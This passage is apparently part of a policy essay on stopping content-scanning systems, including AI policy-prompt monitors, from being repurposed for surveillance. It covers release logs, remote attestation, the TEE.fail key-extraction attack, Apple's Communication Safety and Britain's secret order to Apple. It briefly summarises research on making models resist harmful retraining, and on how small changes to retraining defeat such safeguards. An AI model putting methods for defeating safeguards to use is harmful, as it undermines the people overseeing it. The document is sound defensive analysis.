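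Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015 Google found from the logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. But logs are useful only if people read them. Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, the first in February 2024. They did not come to light until September 2025, and Cloudflare acknowledged that its own monitoring had failed to catch them.

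Researchers also can't tell from a log entry what a version of the software does. They need the software itself, and preferably source code that they can compile into an identical copy. If phones download the target list separately, the list needs its own log, because the software's hash stays the same when the list changes.

### Proving which prompt a server uses

A policy prompt usually runs on the operator's server, where outsiders cannot see it. xAI published Grok's prompts, but publication alone does not prove which prompt is running. Remote attestation could provide some of that proof:

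1. As the server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs those hashes with a key that is very difficult to extract.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public log.
4. If it finds them, the device encrypts its message so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promised to publish every production version of the software for researchers within 90 days of logging it. Requests travel through a relay run by another company, which makes it harder for Apple to send one person's requests to a compromised server.

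Other companies have since built similar systems. WhatsApp's Private Processing, introduced in 2025, lets an AI model summarise messages, and WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, says this does not allow it to read them. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, publishes its software in a form that outsiders can rebuild and compare with what the server is running. All of these systems protect people who use an AI assistant, and using attestation to restrain a monitor would be a new application.

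The operator could attest a policy prompt by including its text in the software that the hardware measures. If someone added a clause about political messages to a fraud filter's prompt, the hash would change, and users' devices would stop sending messages until the new version appeared in the log.

This would show that one server was using the published policy, but the operator could still copy messages before they reached that server and check them elsewhere with a different prompt. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar problem with AI developers, who could run other software on other machines.

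The hardware can also fail. The same paper notes that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and the operator usually has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, an attacker could forge an attestation. The researchers did not test Apple's servers.

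Even a perfect attestation proves only which words the model received, not how broadly the model applies the term "misleading", whether it treats two dialects equally, or what the company does with a verdict. An operator that used an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard would be easier to check, because anyone could run the same model and policy on their own test messages, whereas testing a secret model would require the operator's permission.

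### Detectors that recognise one thing

Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes because they detect a pattern of small circles printed on the notes. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified the pattern in 2002 and called it the EURion constellation.

The copier detects the circles rather than money itself, so printing the same pattern on another document would probably stop some machines from copying it. Only someone who controls a document before it is printed can repurpose the detector this way, so a government could not use it against a leaflet already in circulation. The method works for banknotes because central banks design them, but it would not work for abuse images because offenders will not mark their own.

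A classifier trained to recognise one category is the nearest equivalent for unmarked pictures or text. Changing its target takes more work than editing a list, but engineers can often retrain it with a modest number of examples. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University tried to make such retraining harder. They trained a small language model to identify people's professions from short biographies. During training they simulated attempts to adapt the model to identify gender, and adjusted its weights so that those attempts would fail. The finished model could still identify professions but was largely useless as a starting point for identifying gender.

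Later work on larger models has had mixed results. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived thousands of steps of retraining, but later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the retraining could defeat such safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about biological threats before training began. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text.

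The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information missing from their training data if someone included it in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for monitors that read a written policy, because the policy can describe the new target. These methods might help restrict a narrow classifier, but they are unlikely to confine a model whose main advantage is that it follows new instructions. A government with enough data could also train a new model from scratch.

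### Warnings that stay on the phone

Limiting what happens after a match can also reduce the harm from repurposing. Apple's Communication Safety blurs nude pictures on a child's device, offers advice and asks whether the child really wants to see or send them. The device does the analysis, and Apple does not learn the result.

Apple originally intended to notify parents if a child under 13 went ahead, but dropped this before launch after critics warned that it could endanger some children. The feature has grown considerably since then:

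| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Launched in Messages in the United States, for photographs, if parents switched it on |
| September 2023 | On by default for children under 13; extended to videos, AirDrop transfers and other features; optional version for adults |
| October 2024 | Trial began in Australia allowing children to report nude pictures to Apple |
| September 2025 | Extended to live FaceTime calls and shared photo albums; protections on by default for ages 13 to 17 |

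Throughout this period, the feature looked only for nudity. It grew mostly by checking more people and more kinds of content. The Australian trial changed what the feature was used for, because Apple could pass a report to the police, though only if the child chose to send it. The report could include the pictures and nearby messages.

Apple also lets other developers use its nudity detector in their apps. Its contract forbids them to send the results off the device, but an app could break that rule. Governments are also interested in such detectors. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Britain wanted Apple and Google to block nude images on phones unless users proved they were adults.

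A more radical update could make the feature useful for surveillance by having it detect political symbols or send results to Apple.

### Britain's order to Apple

In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make data protected by its Advanced Data Protection setting accessible, including data belonging to users in other countries. This optional iCloud setting keeps the keys to backups, photographs and other data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data. The order concerned stored data, not a target list, but it shows what a government can demand from a company that controls a security system.

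The order is called a technical capability notice. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can issue one if the minister decides it is necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner approves. It can require a company to remove encryption that the company applied, and can cover actions outside Britain. The company must comply, and needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

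Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to carry out any later warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. Similarly, once a matching engine is running, somebody can supply new targets separately.

Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the setting from new users in Britain. In its public explanation, the company did not mention a notice and said only that it could "no longer offer" the feature there and had never built a backdoor. The change affected ten categories of data, including backups, photographs and notes, while iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple said it could not switch the setting off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. By November 2026 Apple had not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical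 capability notice* (2026).

Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection avoided the need for a backdoor but still gave the government much of what it wanted. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to most of a user's backups and can open them if it receives a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied, although the details of the notice remain secret.

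American pressure seems to have narrowed the order. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September that apparently applied only to British users.

Apple needed British permission even to discuss the matter with its own government. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the case, quote a letter from two members of the US Congress saying that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss it further with Congress.

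On 19 November 2026, the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a British court or tribunal had confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. The tribunal inferred that officials had authorised earlier briefings to newspapers, so confirmation would tell Britain's enemies little. It did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that question is likely in the first half of 2027.

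A government spokesperson said after the ruling that Apple had lawfully helped the police for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson argued that elected governments and independent judges, rather than company boardrooms, should make decisions affecting public safety. Apple questions whether the Act allows ministers to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than necessary.

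The answer could determine whether companies may keep offering designs that prevent them from complying. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the government require companies to report certain changes before introducing them. According to the government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes*, this is meant to give officials time to understand how a change could affect lawful access. A company that challenges a notice must also hold off certain changes to its service while the minister reviews the notice. The government could therefore learn of a more secure design, and issue a notice, before any customers received it.

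### What would survive a secret order

Some controls would prevent a company from complying with a government order using its existing software. If only users hold the decryption keys, the company cannot decrypt their stored data. If a list needs signatures from three organisations in different countries, the company cannot install a new list alone. A feature that sends no reports cannot start identifying people until somebody changes the software. These controls are not permanent, because a government could order the company to write a new version that ignores the signatures or sends copies of the keys.

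Release logs and attestation would make that new version visible, as long as phones refused to run any version missing from the log. Researchers might still need weeks to work out what had changed. A waiting period would also reveal a change before it took effect, unless the government could order the company to skip the wait. Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection was easier to notice because British customers could no longer turn the feature on.

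An expiry date on a government order limits neither who can change a list nor what it can be used for. The company would have to comply until that date, and the government could renew the order in secret. A promise to refuse government demands, an internal review process or a contract with developers wouldn't set these limits either, because a government order can override them. Approval by five signers would also fail if the government could compel three of them and forbid them to talk about it.

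Each control works better with some support from the law:

| Control | Legal support it needs |
|---|---|
| Approval by several signers | A published scope, and protection for signers who refuse changes outside it |
| Waiting period or expiry date | Public notice, and a court or legislature that can reject the change |
| Release log or attestation | Outside auditors with the right to inspect the software and test the policy's effect |
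| Single-purpose detector | A published purpose, and a new approval before anyone retrains it |
| Warning without reporting | A ban on sending results elsewhere without notice to users |

People also need a way to appeal, whichever control the system uses. British law lets a company ask for a review of a notice and then appeal to the tribunal, but secrecy rules may prevent its customers from ever learning that the notice exists. Privacy groups were able to challenge the order to Apple because journalists had already reported it. A law on target lists could require the curator to announce every new category and the operator to tell people when a match had affected them, with a delay if immediate notice would spoil an investigation. Auditors would need legal permission to view the images behind the hashes and the power to publish a finding that an entry did not belong on the list.
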